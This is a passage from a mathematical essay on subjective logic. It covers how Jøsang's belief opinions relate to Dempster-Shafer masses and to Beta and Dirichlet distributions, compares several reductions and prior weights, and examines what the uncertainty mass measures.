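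The two sides also disagree about what the interval means. Jøsang argues that belief functions can estimate probabilities but not bound them, because nobody can know the probability of a real event, or its bounds, with certainty. Dezert and colleagues reply that the masses do determine a lower and an upper bound. Their arithmetic is right, as the murder case showed, but a real frequency may still lie outside the interval.

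*Base Rates for Belief Functions* (Jøsang, O'Hara and O'Grady, 2010) gives the example of a bag with nine red marbles and one black. Someone draws one marble, and it is black. The imprecise Dirichlet model, Walley's method for deriving lower and upper probabilities from counts, then gives black a lower probability of 1/3 at its usual setting, which is above the actual proportion of 1/10. An opinion based on the same draw would have b = 1/3, so its interval would also exclude the actual proportion.

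### Keeping the count fixed

From 2003, Jøsang also used another way of reducing a frame, which he called "normal". It keeps the simple count as the value of a and changes the masses instead. Dezert and colleagues tested it on a frame with three answers, A, B and C, and these masses: 0.10 on A, 0.15 on B, 0.05 on C, 0.10 on {A, B}, 0.10 on {A, C}, 0.20 on {B, C} and 0.30 on the whole frame.

For the proposition A, the original reduction gives b = 0.10, d = 0.40 and u = 0.50. The pignistic probability of A is 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.30. But A is one answer out of three, and a base rate of 1/3 gives only 0.10 + 0.50/3 = 0.267. The 2001 method closes this gap by raising a to 0.40. The normal method leaves a at 1/3 and moves some of the uncertainty mass to belief:

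mass moved = (P − b − a·u) / (1 − a) = (0.30 − 0.267) / (2/3) = 0.05

The result is b = 0.15, d = 0.40 and u = 0.45. If b + a·u had exceeded P, the method would have moved mass from uncertainty to disbelief.

Belief in A has risen from 0.10 to 0.15 without any new evidence for A. This narrows the belief interval from [0.10, 0.60] to [0.15, 0.60], so b no longer equals the belief that the original mass function gives to A. Dezert and colleagues write that the normal model has "never been seriously justified". Their complaint is easy to understand here, because the model moves the 0.05 only to give the correct probability with a base rate of 1/3.

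In his 2006 paper *Belief Calculus*, Jøsang proposed another method, a "smooth" reduction that rescales disbelief and uncertainty by the same factor. Dezert and colleagues proposed one based on Shannon entropy, which measures how widely a probability distribution is spread. Merging B and C into a single answer lowers the entropy of the pignistic probabilities from 1.571 bits to 0.881, so their method shrinks the uncertainty mass in the same proportion. All four methods give A a probability of 0.30.

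| Reduction | b | d | u | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2001) | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| Normal | 0.150 | 0.400 | 0.450 | 0.333 |
| Smooth | 0.141 | 0.382 | 0.477 | 0.333 |
| Entropy-based | 0.207 | 0.513 | 0.280 | 0.333 |

Dezert and colleagues consider their method better justified than Jøsang's, though they say its practical value remains to be shown. But it has a serious defect of its own, because grouping two answers together can turn total ignorance into partial knowledge. When there is no evidence, the whole frame has a mass of 1. Grouping two answers lowers the entropy from 1.585 bits to 0.918, and their formulas give A a belief of 0.14, a disbelief of 0.28 and an uncertainty mass of only 0.58. Jøsang's normal method at least leaves a vacuous mass function vacuous.

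Jøsang acknowledged in *Belief Calculus* that adjusting the masses can produce inconsistencies when people later combine their opinions by cumulative fusion, then called consensus. No adjustment is necessary if the sets with mass, apart from the whole frame, do not overlap and x is one of them. The infection in the medical example meets this condition. Its base rate is 2/3 because it covers two of the three illnesses, and b + a·u = 0.429 + (2/3) × 0.286 = 0.619, which matches its pignistic probability. Flu does not meet the condition, and a base rate of 1/3 gives 0.238 instead of its pignistic probability of 0.310.

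Jøsang's *Probabilistic Logic under Uncertainty* defines binomial opinions only for mass functions without such overlaps. This removes the need for adjustments, but it excludes much of the evidence that Dempster-Shafer theory was meant to handle, such as one witness pointing to Peter or John and another to John or Mary.

### From a count to a prior probability

The same 2007 paper defined the base rate as a prior probability, as it is today. A person may choose any base rates that sum to 1 over the frame, with equal shares as the default. Jøsang noted that this makes the projected probability "independent from the internal structure of the state space" (the frame).

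The change was gradual. *Belief Calculus* used the name "base rate" and described it as belief in the absence of evidence, but its formula still divided the number of answers in x by the number in the frame. *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (December 2007) still equated the base rate with the proportion of answers contained in x. The newer meaning has since become standard, as in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), which adds that people often set the base rate to 0.5 when there are two answers.

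Jøsang and colleagues use a medical example to explain why the change is needed. A doctor has not yet examined a new patient for an infectious disease, so her evidence about him is vacuous. The frame has two answers, "infected" and "not infected". Splitting the probability equally between them gives him a 1/2 chance of having the disease, which is far too high if only one person in a hundred has it. With a base rate of 0.01, the opinion (0, 0, 1, 0.01) gives the right probability and still shows that she has no evidence about this patient.

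A separate base rate lets the doctor keep what she knows about the population apart from what she knows about the patient. If she instead put the statistics into the mass function, with 0.01 on "infected" and 0.99 on "not infected", u would be 0, as if she had nothing more to learn. Dempster's rule could never make u positive again, because intersecting a single answer with any set yields either that answer or the empty set.

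It also answers part of the complaint about redundancy. The opinions (0, 0, 1, 0.01) and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) have the same belief interval, from 0 to 1, but their projected probabilities are 0.01 and 0.5. P also changes as evidence comes in, while the prior stays fixed. Dezert and colleagues further object that two people with different values of a must be using different frames, so combining their opinions makes no sense. This is true if a depends only on the number of possible answers, but two doctors using the same frame can have different values of a because they disagree about how common a disease is.

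In 2001, all four numbers in an opinion came from the Dempster-Shafer frame and its masses. Now only b, d and u do, and the person has to get the base rate from elsewhere. Jøsang and his colleagues describe base rates as an addition to belief functions, and in his 2013 draft he calls opinions a generalisation of belief functions for that reason.

Nor does a prior remove the difficulty with overlapping sets. Jøsang and colleagues replace the equal split with one in proportion to the base rates:

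P(x) = Σ m(B) · a(x ∩ B) / a(B), summing over the sets B with positive mass

Suppose the base rates are 0.5 for flu, 0.3 for a cold and 0.2 for an allergy. Flu then gets 0.5/0.8 of the mass on {flu, cold} and half of the mass on the frame, for a total probability of 0.411. The binomial opinion about flu has b = 0 and u = 0.714, so with a base rate of 0.5 it gives a probability of 0.357. This is lower because the reduced opinion has lost the information that much of its uncertainty mass excludes an allergy. Recovering 0.411 requires adjusting either the masses or the base rate.

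An analyst must also enter the base rate as a single number, even if she has no idea what it should be, and the opinion has nowhere to record how unsure she is of it. People can often estimate the base rate from statistics for diseases and other repeated events, but Jøsang and colleagues concede that it may be very uncertain for events that happen only once. They use equal shares when nothing else is known, so the probability again depends on how finely someone has divided the frame.

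## How an opinion becomes a Beta distribution

An opinion can be derived from counts of successes and failures as well as from a mass function. The counts determine a Beta distribution, which can then be converted into an opinion. The conversion also works in reverse, so every opinion with nonzero uncertainty corresponds to a Beta distribution over an unknown probability.

### From counts to a distribution

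Let r be the amount of evidence for x and s the amount against it. In the simplest case, r and s are numbers of trials. Before any evidence, the probability of x is the base rate a, so the prior Beta distribution should have mean a. The mean doesn't determine the sum of the distribution's parameters, α + β, which is called the prior weight W. The prior is then Beta(aW, (1 − a)W).

Bayes' rule then adds the counts to the parameters, as it did for the coin:

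α = r + aW

β = s + (1 − a)W

mean = (r + aW) / (r + s + W)

The prior therefore acts like W extra observations, of which a share a favours x. W is usually 2.

In 2001, Jøsang wrote the constant 2 directly into his formulas. He took the standard result for two equally likely outcomes, extended it to other base rates, and checked that the means still behaved like probabilities. If a process has t possible outcomes, and outcome i has occurred nᵢ times in N trials, the mean probability of outcome i is (nᵢ + 2/t) / (N + 2). These means sum to 1, but they would with any other positive number in place of 2, so the check supports the form of the rule but doesn't determine the value of W.

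### From the distribution to the opinion

The next step is to find b, d and u. Jøsang requires the opinion's projected probability to equal the mean of the distribution:

b + a·u = (r + aW) / (r + s + W)

He also requires b to rise with r and d to rise with s, while u falls as evidence comes in. He then splits the right-hand side in two:

b + a·u = r / (r + s + W) + a · W / (r + s + W)

Let T stand for r + s + W, the total weight of the evidence and the prior. Matching the terms on each side gives b and u, and d is what remains:

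b = r / T

d = s / T

u = W / T

Matching the terms is a choice, because the three unknowns b, d and u have to satisfy only two equations, the one for the mean and b + d + u = 1. The requirements about rising and falling rule out some solutions but still leave more than one. With W = 2, for example, one could set u = 1/(r + s + 1) and adjust b and d to keep the mean right. Seven successes and one failure, with a base rate of 1/2, would then give the opinion (0.744, 0.144, 0.111, 0.5). Its projected probability is 0.8, the same as under Jøsang's formulas, and this mapping meets all his stated requirements.

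We can rule this alternative out by also requiring that the masses depend only on the evidence. If the base rate drops to 0.1, the alternative lowers b from 0.744 to 0.709, though nobody has observed anything new. Jøsang's formulas keep b at 0.7. If b and u can't depend on a, the equation for the mean has to hold for every a with the same b and u, which is possible only if the terms match one by one. This condition makes sense for anybody who wants to keep background knowledge separate from evidence about the case in hand.

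Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014), in *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, give a shorter derivation that does not use the Beta distribution. They require that b/d = r/s, that b + d + u = 1, that u = 1 when there is no evidence, and that u approaches 0 as evidence grows without limit. They conclude that b = r/(r + s + c), d = s/(r + s + c) and u = c/(r + s + c) for some positive constant c.

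The conclusion doesn't follow, because setting u = 4/(r + s + 2)² and dividing the rest between b and d in the ratio r to s also satisfies all four conditions. For seven successes and one failure, this gives (b, d, u) = (0.84, 0.12, 0.04). The proof assumes that if b + d approaches 1, its denominator must be the total evidence plus a constant, but it could also be the total plus a term that shrinks as evidence grows.

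Jøsang's requirement about the mean repairs the argument. Write b = kr and d = ks, which keeps the ratio right. Equating the projected probability with the mean then gives

k · [r − a(r + s)] = [r − a(r + s)] / (r + s + W)

so k = 1/(r + s + W), unless the observed frequency happens to equal the base rate. In that case the mean is a for every k, and continuity with neighbouring cases has to settle the matter. Either extra condition, masses independent of the base rate or masses in proportion to the evidence, is thus enough to complete the derivation.

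### Seven successes and one failure

With a = 1/2 and W = 2, seven successes and one failure give α = 7 + 1 = 8 and β = 1 + 1 = 2. The masses are 7/10, 1/10 and 2/10, so the opinion is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5). It corresponds to Beta(8, 2), which has a mean of 0.8 and a peak at 0.875.

Dividing b and d by u recovers the counts:

r = W·b / u

s = W·d / u

Here r = 2 × 0.7/0.2 = 7 and s = 2 × 0.1/0.2 = 1. The same formulas apply to opinions that do not come from counting. The opinion (0.40, 0.10, 0.50, 0.60), which came from masses on a frame of four answers, has r = 1.6 and s = 0.4. Its distribution is Beta(2.8, 1.2), with a mean of 0.70, equal to its projected probability. The value 1.6 expresses the strength of the opinion in units of observations, on the convention that the prior is worth two, and is not a count of observed successes.

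The inverse divides by u, so it fails for dogmatic opinions, which have u = 0. As u shrinks towards 0, the counts grow without limit and the curve narrows to a spike at b. Jøsang suggested that one could exclude dogmatic opinions. Škorić and colleagues do so because infinite evidence is unrealistic in their setting, where people rate one another after transactions.

### How much the prior should weigh

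W is usually set to 2 so that the vacuous opinion about an evenly balanced question is uniform. With no evidence, α = aW and β = (1 − a)W, and the distribution is uniform only if both equal 1. Adding the two equations gives W = 2, so a = 1/2. Ben's opinion about the coin, (0, 0, 1, 0.5), is therefore Beta(1, 1).

No other base rate gives a flat curve. The doctor who has not yet examined her patient holds the opinion (0, 0, 1, 0.01), which corresponds to Beta(0.02, 1.98). About 89 per cent of this distribution lies below 0.001, and the rest is spread thinly over much higher values. Her opinion is as vacuous as Ben's, but her distribution is far from uniform.

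*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) explains W = 2 as artificially adding one success and one failure. That is correct for Ben, but for the doctor the prior adds 0.02 of an infection and 1.98 of a non-infection.

The choice of W makes a large difference when there is little evidence. These are the results for seven successes and one failure with a base rate of 1/2:

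| W | Distribution | b | d | u | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(7.5, 1.5) | 0.778 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.833 |
| 2 | Beta(8, 2) | 0.700 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| 8 | Beta(11, 5) | 0.438 | 0.063 | 0.500 | 0.688 |

The uncertainty mass u is 1/2 when the amount of evidence equals the prior weight W. Škorić and colleagues therefore describe this weight, their constant c, as a soft threshold beyond which the evidence begins to justify an opinion. They leave its value to the context and note that the projected probability equals the mean of the distribution for any value, so the requirement about the mean is no reason to choose W = 2 either. Two analysts can compare their values of u only if they used the same W.

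A flat curve is also only one possible neutral starting point. Jeffreys' prior, which statisticians often use, has W = 1 for a question with two answers. Its density, Beta(1/2, 1/2), is highest near 0 and 1.

### More than two answers

For a question with k answers, the Dirichlet distribution replaces the Beta. It is a distribution over sets of probabilities p₁, …, pₖ that sum to 1, and its density is proportional to the product of pᵢ^(αᵢ − 1) over all the answers. Each answer has its own count rᵢ and base rate aᵢ, with αᵢ = rᵢ + aᵢW. If R is the sum of the counts, then bᵢ = rᵢ/(R + W) and u = W/(R + W). Suppose that each of three answers has occurred once, that their base rates are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, and that W = 2. Each answer then has a belief mass of 0.2, and u = 0.4. The parameters are 2.5, 1.25 and 1.25, so the projected probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. With two answers, these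 formulas reduce to the Beta formulas.

With three answers, a weight of 2 no longer produces a flat prior. If the base rates are equal, each parameter starts at 2/3, and the density rises towards the corners, where one answer has nearly all the probability. A flat density needs a parameter of 1 for every answer, so W must equal k, the number of answers.

*Noninformative Prior Weights for Dirichlet PDFs* (Jøsang, Cho and Chen, 2022) shows that setting W = k makes the projected probability respond too slowly to evidence when k, the number of possible answers, is large. Suppose there are 100 possible answers and one of them has turned up in all of the first 100 trials. Its projected probability is only 0.505 with W = 100, compared with 0.98 with W = 2. Jeffreys' prior, which has W = k/2, has the same problem. For 2,000 answers its weight is 1,000, and Jøsang, Cho and Chen estimate that it would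 take around 500 observations to have any significant effect.

They propose letting the weight fall as evidence comes in:

W = (k + 2kR) / (1 + kR)

The 2 in the numerator is an adjustable constant, set here to its recommended value. With no evidence, W = k, so the prior is flat. As R grows, W approaches 2. With three possible answers, each observed once, W is already down to 2.1. With two possible answers, W = 2 regardless of the evidence, so binomial opinions are unaffected.

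This is no longer Bayesian updating. With 100 answers, a single observation cuts W from 100 to 2.97. The projected probability of the observed answer rises from 0.01 to 0.26, whereas Bayes' rule would raise it from the flat prior to 2/101, about 0.02. The parameters of the other 99 answers each fall from 1 to 0.03, which can't happen under Bayes' rule because it only adds counts.

The change also has little benefit. It mainly provides a flat curve, which disappears almost as soon as anyone collects data. After one observation, a constant W = 2 gives the observed answer a probability of 0.34, and after a hundred the two methods agree to three decimal places.

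Under the proposal, an analyst with no evidence would also get a different curve for "the ball is red" depending on whether she began with three colours or with "red" and "not red". A constant weight avoids this if the base rate of red stays the same. The two parameters of the Beta distribution for a group of answers are the sum of the group's Dirichlet parameters and the sum of the rest. With W = 2, three equally likely answers have parameters of 2/3 each, so the distribution for any one of them is Beta(2/3, 4/3), which the binomial formulas also give for a base rate of 1/3. With W = 3, the flat Dirichlet leads to Beta(1, 2) instead.

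In *Inference with Multinomial Data*, de Campos and Benavoli compare observed frequencies with estimates based on equal-parameter Dirichlet priors. They judge each by its mean squared error and argue for weakening the prior. A flat prior does not guarantee accurate estimates.

### Formulas that changed

Dezert and colleagues found three different versions of the mapping in Jøsang's work and asked which, if any, was correct. The table shows the result of each version for the masses (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), using W = 2 for the version with an adjustable weight. The projected probability is 0.80 when a = 0.5 and 0.72 when a = 0.1.

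| Version, as Dezert and colleagues report it | α | β | Result for a = 0.5 | Result for a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 paper | 1 + b/u | 1 + d/u | Beta(4.5, 1.5), mean 0.75 | Beta(4.5, 1.5), mean 0.75 |
| 2003–04 papers | 2a + 2b/u | 2(1 − a) + 2d/u | Beta(8, 2), mean 0.80 | Beta(7.2, 2.8), mean 0.72 |
| 2013 draft | 1 + W·b/u | 1 + W·d/u | Beta(8, 2), mean 0.80 | Beta(8, 2), mean 0.80 |

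The 1997 version conflicts with the later ones. Its opinions have three components and no base rate, and it treats b/u and d/u as the evidence counts, which gives half as much evidence as the later versions. It can't produce a Beta parameter below 1, and Dezert and colleagues complain that Jøsang excluded such distributions "for obscure reasons".

The other two versions agree when W = 2 and a = 1/2. For other base rates, the one that Dezert and colleagues attribute to the 2013 draft doesn't match the projected probability. But that version isn't in the draft dated 18 February 2013, where Jøsang gives α = r + aW and β = s + (1 − a)W, with r = W·b/u and s = W·d/u. With W = 2, this is the formula in the middle row, which had already appeared in the 2001 paper. Jøsang kept it in his 2016 tutorial, and Herd and colleagues use it too. So the mapping has changed substantively once, between 1997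 and 2001.

Dezert and colleagues also raise an objection that doesn't depend on the version. They assume the unknown probability lies in the belief interval, and point out that the interval's endpoints can't determine the shape of a distribution inside it. That is true, but Jøsang's distribution isn't confined to the interval. The opinion (0.7, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5) has the belief interval [0.7, 0.9] and maps to Beta(8, 2), which places only 58 per cent of its probability in that interval. About 20 per cent lies below 0.7 and the rest above 0.9.

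The Beta shape comes from an extra assumption, that the masses represent counts from independent trials with a constant rate. Bayes' rule and the choice of prior then determine the curve. If the masses come from the testimony of a witness who may have been drunk, there are no trials, so using a Beta distribution is a convention.

### One curve, several opinions

In 2001, Jøsang called the mapping bijective, meaning that each opinion corresponds to exactly one Beta distribution and vice versa. Dezert and colleagues deny this. An opinion has three free parameters, such as b, d and a, while a Beta distribution has only two, α and β, so the distribution alone doesn't determine the opinion.

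Different opinions can give the same Beta distribution. The opinion (b, d, u, a) = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/2) has counts r = 2 and s = 2, and its prior adds 1 to each, giving Beta(3, 3). The opinion (0.417, 0.25, 1/3, 0.25) has r = 2.5 and s = 1.5, and its prior adds 0.5 and 1.5, again giving Beta(3, 3). Any base rate a strictly between 0 and 1 gives this distribution if b = 1/2 − a/3 and u = 1/3. All these opinions have the same projected probability and the same uncertainty mass, but their belief ranges from just over 1/6 to just under 1/2.

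Jøsang's claim holds for the three numbers r, s and a, which do determine the opinion and can be worked out from it. He labels each distribution with these numbers, so two labels can belong to the same curve. Zennaro, Ivanovska and Jøsang (2018), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Approximation of Subjective Logic Operators*, state the condition more carefully: a distribution determines a unique opinion once W and the base rate are fixed. The formulas are then

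b = (α − aW) / (α + β)

d = (β − (1 − a)W) / (α + β)

u = W / (α + β)

Even when a and W are fixed, some Beta distributions don't correspond to any opinion. With W = 2, Jeffreys' prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), would need an uncertainty mass of 2. Zennaro and colleagues require α and β to exceed 1, which is enough when the base rate is 1/2 but not for all base rates. For example, with a = 0.9, Beta(1.5, 3) would need a belief of −0.07. In general, α must be at least aW and β at least (1 − a)W, which are their values in the prior.

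The lost information doesn't affect predictions of further trials, since four more successes turn Beta(3, 3) into Beta(7, 3) whichever opinion it came from. It matters when someone revises the base rate. Suppose an analyst holding (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/2) learns that the base rate should have been 1/4. She can change a and keep her two successes and two failures, which lowers her projected probability from 0.5 to 0.417. A colleague who kept only Beta(3, 3) could not make this correction without looking up which part of it was evidence.

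## What the uncertainty mass measures

An analyst can get u = 0.2 by adding up masses or by counting eight observations, and the number seems to mean something different in each case. In his 2013 draft, Jøsang defines u as "the amount of uncommitted belief mass". He also interprets it as ignorance about whether x is true, or as second-order probability. The value of u is also the width of the belief interval. These meanings are easy to treat as one idea for a bent coin, but they differ in other cases.

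### Uncommitted belief

The uncertainty mass does not measure ignorance about whether x is true. Nobody knows how a fair coin will land, yet Jøsang's opinion about the coin has no uncertainty. He contrasts it with the chance of life on a planet in a distant solar system, which an observer might also put at 1/2, but with considerable uncertainty. She doesn't know the truth in either case, but she has good grounds for the 1/2 she gives the coin and hardly any for the planet.

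"Uncommitted belief" passes this test, because her belief about the coin is fully committed, half to heads and half to tails. But belief can be uncommitted for more than one reason. *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions* (Jøsang, Cho and Chen, 2018) separates vacuity, a lack of evidence, from vagueness, which comes from evidence that fits more than one answer. In one example, a colour-blind person can see for certain that a ball is red or green, not black or white. In an opinion about all four colours, she puts a mass of 1 on {red, green}, and her uncertainty mass is 0. Reducing the frame to "red" and "not red" by the 2001 method then gives b = 0, d = 0 and u = 1. She now appears as uncertain as someone who hasn't looked, although looking again wouldn't help her.

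Jøsang and colleagues write that binomial opinions never contain vagueness. This is true of the notation, because in a frame with two answers, the only set with more than one answer is the whole frame. But reducing a larger frame to two answers can hide vagueness inside u. Their worked example has three answers, with masses of 0.1 on x₁, 0.1 on x₂, 0.6 on {x₁, x₂} and 0.2 on the whole frame. The vacuity is 0.2, but the 2001 method gives x₁ an uncertainty mass of 0.8 because it adds the 0.6 on {x₁, x₂} to the vacuity.

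Testimony causes a different problem, because u then measures the quality of a source rather than the quantity of evidence. Betty's report about the fallen tree gives Shafer a belief of 0.9 and leaves 0.1 uncommitted, which is the probability that she is unreliable. With W = 2, those masses convert to r = 18 and s = 0, the same as eighteen favourable observations. If Betty were reliable 99 per cent of the time, r would be 198, although Shafer would still have heard only one report.

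### The width of an interval

The belief interval [b, b + u] has width u, and Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model gives this width a meaning in ordinary probability theory. Walley designed the model in 1996 for problems with no prior information, such as predicting the colour of the next marble from a bag of unknown contents. A person who doesn't know which colours are in the bag can't list the possible outcomes, so Walley proposed that her conclusions should not depend on which list she uses. Equal prior probabilities break this rule, because red starts at 1/2 on a list of two colours and at 1/10 on a list of ten.

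An NC State University (2022) lecture sets out the construction. It describes a Dirichlet prior by a mean for each colour and an overall weight, which corresponds to W. Walley fixes the weight and lets the means take every possible value, so the analyst starts with a whole set of priors and applies Bayes' rule to each of them. If red has turned up r times in n draws, a prior with mean t for red gives a posterior mean of (r + tW) / (n + W). Moving t from 0 to 1 produces the two extremes:

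lower probability = r / (n + W)

upper probability = (r + W) / (n + W)

With n = r + s, these are b and b + u. The uncertainty mass is therefore how much the projected probability would rise if the base rate went from 0 to 1 and the evidence stayed the same. This also follows from the formula P = b + a·u, since u multiplies the base rate a.

Bernard (2006) illustrates the problem in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* with six draws: blue, green, blue, blue, green, red. In a worked example for a statistical software package, Lee uses W = 2 and calculates a lower probability of 0.125 and an upper probability of 0.375 for red. The corresponding opinion has b = 0.125 and u = 0.25. Neither value depends on the list of colours, but if the base rates are equal, the projected probability falls from 0.208 with three colours to 0.15 with ten.

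Jøsang does not accept Walley's way of deriving the interval. In their 2010 paper on base rates, Jøsang and colleagues argue that belief and plausibility cannot rest on uncertainty about the base rate. They hold that the structure of the frame determines the base rate when it is known, and that otherwise a person has to estimate it. This view suits the doctor who knows that one person in a hundred has a disease. She has no reason to consider a base rate of 0.9, and she would be ignoring what she knows if she gave a new patient an upper probability of 1. The view works much less well for the bag of marbles, because any single base rate for red would be a guess.

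Jøsang holds that belief functions only estimate probabilities, so the interval need not contain the true rate. The example of the bag with nine red marbles and one black supports him, because a single black draw puts the whole interval for black above the true proportion. The example is less of a problem for Walley's view, which treats a lower probability as a cautious betting rate. Someone who has seen only one marble, a black one, may sensibly pay up to 1/3 for a ticket worth 1 if the next is black. Someone who had looked inside the bag would pay less, but she has more information.

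As data accumulates, the interval becomes less likely to contain the true rate, because its width shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n while the typical error in an observed frequency shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. After seven successes and one failure, the interval contains about 58 per cent of the Beta distribution. After a thousand tosses, Ada's interval runs from 0.499 to 0.501 and contains only about 5 per cent of her Beta distribution. If many people each tossed a fair coin a thousand times, only about 8 per cent would get an interval that included 1/2.

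To get a range that probably contains the rate, one should use the Beta distribution itself. The middle 95 per cent of Ada's distribution runs from about 0.469 to 0.531, a range about thirty times as wide as her belief interval.

### Scarcity of evidence

When the masses come from counts, u = W / (r + s + W), which is the prior's share of the total weight of prior and evidence. It is therefore the same whether the observations all point the same way or are evenly split, and whether the base rate is 0.5 or 0.01. If the observations are comparable and W stays fixed, u is an exact measure of how little evidence there is. Jøsang and colleagues (2018) add that if old evidence never loses its value, vacuity (u) can only fall over time.

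It is tempting to treat u as the spread of the Beta distribution too, but the spread also depends on the projected probability. Since the mean is P, the formula for the variance becomes

variance = P(1 − P) / (α + β + 1)

The parameters sum to r + s + W, which equals W/u. Substituting this gives

variance = P(1 − P) · u / (W + u)

For a given u, the variance is largest at P = 1/2 and shrinks as P approaches 0 or 1.

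| Evidence | Base rate | u | P | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for, 4 against | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.151 |
| 7 for, 1 against | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.121 |
| 8 for, 0 against | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.900 | 0.090 |
| 7 for, 0 against | 0.5 | 0.222 | 0.889 | 0.099 |
| none | 0.5 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.289 |
| none | 0.01 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.057 |

The three opinions based on eight observations have the same u but quite different spreads. The standard deviation and u can also move in opposite directions. After seven successes and no failures, the standard deviation is 0.099. A failure on the eighth observation lowers u from 0.222 to 0.2 but raises the standard deviation to 0.121, because the failure moves the estimate away from 1.

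The last row describes the doctor who has not examined her patient, so her u is 1. Her distribution is still narrower than one based on eight coin tosses, because the disease is rare. Ben would need more than seventy tosses, evenly divided between heads and tails, to get his standard deviation as low as hers.

Dividing the variance by P(1 − P) removes the effect of P and leaves u / (W + u). Since P(1 − P) is the total variance of the next result, u determines the proportion of that variance that comes from ignorance rather than chance. This proportion is one third for Ben and the doctor, and one eleventh after any eight observations. The absolute amount also depends on P.

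### A connection with entropy

Entropy is another common measure of uncertainty, which raises the question of whether u is a form of entropy. Muller, in *An Unforeseen Equivalence between Uncertainty and Entropy*, tries two obvious candidates and finds that neither changes consistently with the amount of evidence.

The entropy of the distribution over p fails for much the same reason as the variance. It rises from −1.74 bits for Beta(8, 1) to −1.15 bits for Beta(8, 2), even though Beta(8, 2) includes an extra observation. (Muller prints both figures without their minus signs, which makes the rise look like a fall.) The other candidate is the entropy of the next trial, averaged over the possible values of p. For a process that succeeds about half the time, this entropy rises as evidence accumulates, from 0.72 bits for a flat distribution to 0.97 bits for Beta(14, 16), because the observer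 is learning that the process is unpredictable.

A third quantity does match. Suppose someone draws two rates, p and q, independently from the same Beta distribution. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the cost of forecasting with q when the true rate is p:

D(p, q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

It is zero if the rates are equal. Muller proves that its average over all such pairs is

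E[D(p, q)] = 1 / (α + β) = u / W

With W = 2, the average divergence is therefore half the uncertainty mass. For seven successes and one failure, the average divergence is 0.1 and u is 0.2. Muller worked with a flat prior, but the theorem covers every Beta distribution, so the result holds for any base rate strictly between 0 and 1. It therefore applies to the doctor, whose average divergence is 1/2, the same as Ben's. Her distribution is narrow, but the rates in it differ by enormous factors, and divergence depends on ratios between probabilities.

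Muller calls the equivalence surprising and says that his proof doesn't explain it. A shorter derivation helps. Weighting Beta(α, β) by p turns it into Beta(α + 1, β), the distribution after one more success. The first term of the average divergence is therefore P times the amount by which a success would raise the average of ln p. For a Beta distribution, that amount is 1/α − 1/(α + β). A failure raises the average of ln(1 − p) by 1/β − 1/(α + β). Weighting the two by their probabilities, α/(α + β) and β/(α + β), gives

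2/(α + β) − (α + β)/(α + β)² = 1/(α + β)

The average divergence is thus the amount an observer can expect to learn from the next trial, measured by the rise in the average log probability of the result. This amount is large for an observer with little evidence and almost zero for Ada.

The entropy measure also extends u to distributions that are not Beta. Muller takes an equal mixture of Beta(3, 1), Beta(2, 2) and Beta(1, 3), each of which represents two observations and has u = 1/2 when W = 2. The mixture is exactly flat, and its average divergence corresponds to u = 1. It could describe the beliefs of someone who knows that two trials took place and considers zero, one and two successes equally likely. She has learned nothing about the success rate, so the entropy measure rightly leaves u at 1, whereas counting the trials would lower it to 1/2.

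### Conflict in the evidence

Four successes and four failures give the same u as eight successes, but they are far less help to someone who has to decide whether the next trial will succeed. The 2018 paper by Jøsang and colleagues introduces a separate measure, dissonance, for belief divided between incompatible answers. It compares belief masses in pairs. The balance of two masses is 1 when they are equal and 0 when one of them is zero:

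balance = 1 − |b₁ − b₂| / (b₁ + b₂)

The dissonance of an opinion is the sum of its belief masses, each multiplied by its mass-weighted average balance with the others. With two answers, this is twice the smaller of b and d. It is 0 for eight successes, 0.2 for seven successes and one failure, and 0.8 for four of each.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (2021) shows the contrast with three pairs of evidence values for two categories: (1, 99), (50, 50) and (1, 1). If these are Beta parameters with a flat prior, (1, 99) and (50, 50) both have u = 0.02, but their dissonance is 0 and 0.98. The pair (1, 1) has u = 1 and no dissonance. The evidence strongly favors one category in the (1, 99) case. In the (50, 50) case there is plenty of evidence but it favors neither category, while in the (1, 1) case there is no evidence.

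Dissonance adds no information to the opinion, since b and d already determine it, but it makes the difference between ignorance and indecision easier to see. Jøsang and colleagues illustrate this difference with the opinion (0.5, 0.5, 0, a), which has zero uncertainty mass but still leaves a decision maker unable to choose.

Evidence with high dissonance often has nothing wrong with it, despite the name. Jøsang and colleagues attribute dissonance to faulty sensors, deception or a situation that changes between accurate observations. Ada's opinion has a dissonance of 0.998, but none of these explanations applies to her coin. Her 500 tails do not contradict her 500 heads, because a fair coin produces both. If a thousand witnesses split evenly over whether Oswald shot Kennedy, half of them must be wrong. Both cases have the same dissonance, although only the witnesses disagree about a fact.

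### Events that happen only once

Jøsang's example of an unconfident probability was the 1/2 that someone might give to Oswald's guilt. A University of Oslo article published by Science Norway says that this estimate "might be totally wrong". It can't be wrong in the way an estimate of a coin's rate of heads can, because Oswald's guilt has no rate to compare it with. A flat Beta distribution over the probability of his guilt is therefore hard to interpret. It can't be a forecast of what a conclusive investigation would show, because such a forecast would put half the probability at 0 and half at 1.

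Jøsang and colleagues call the uncertainty about Oswald epistemic and the uncertainty about a possibly loaded die aleatory. By the more usual definitions, such as those in the University of Dundee's *Types of uncertainty*, not knowing whether a die is loaded would also be epistemic. The distinction Jøsang and colleagues draw is closer to one between repeatable and unrepeatable events. *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2022), co-written by Jøsang, links opinions about unrepeatable events to a procedure called uncertainty maximisation.

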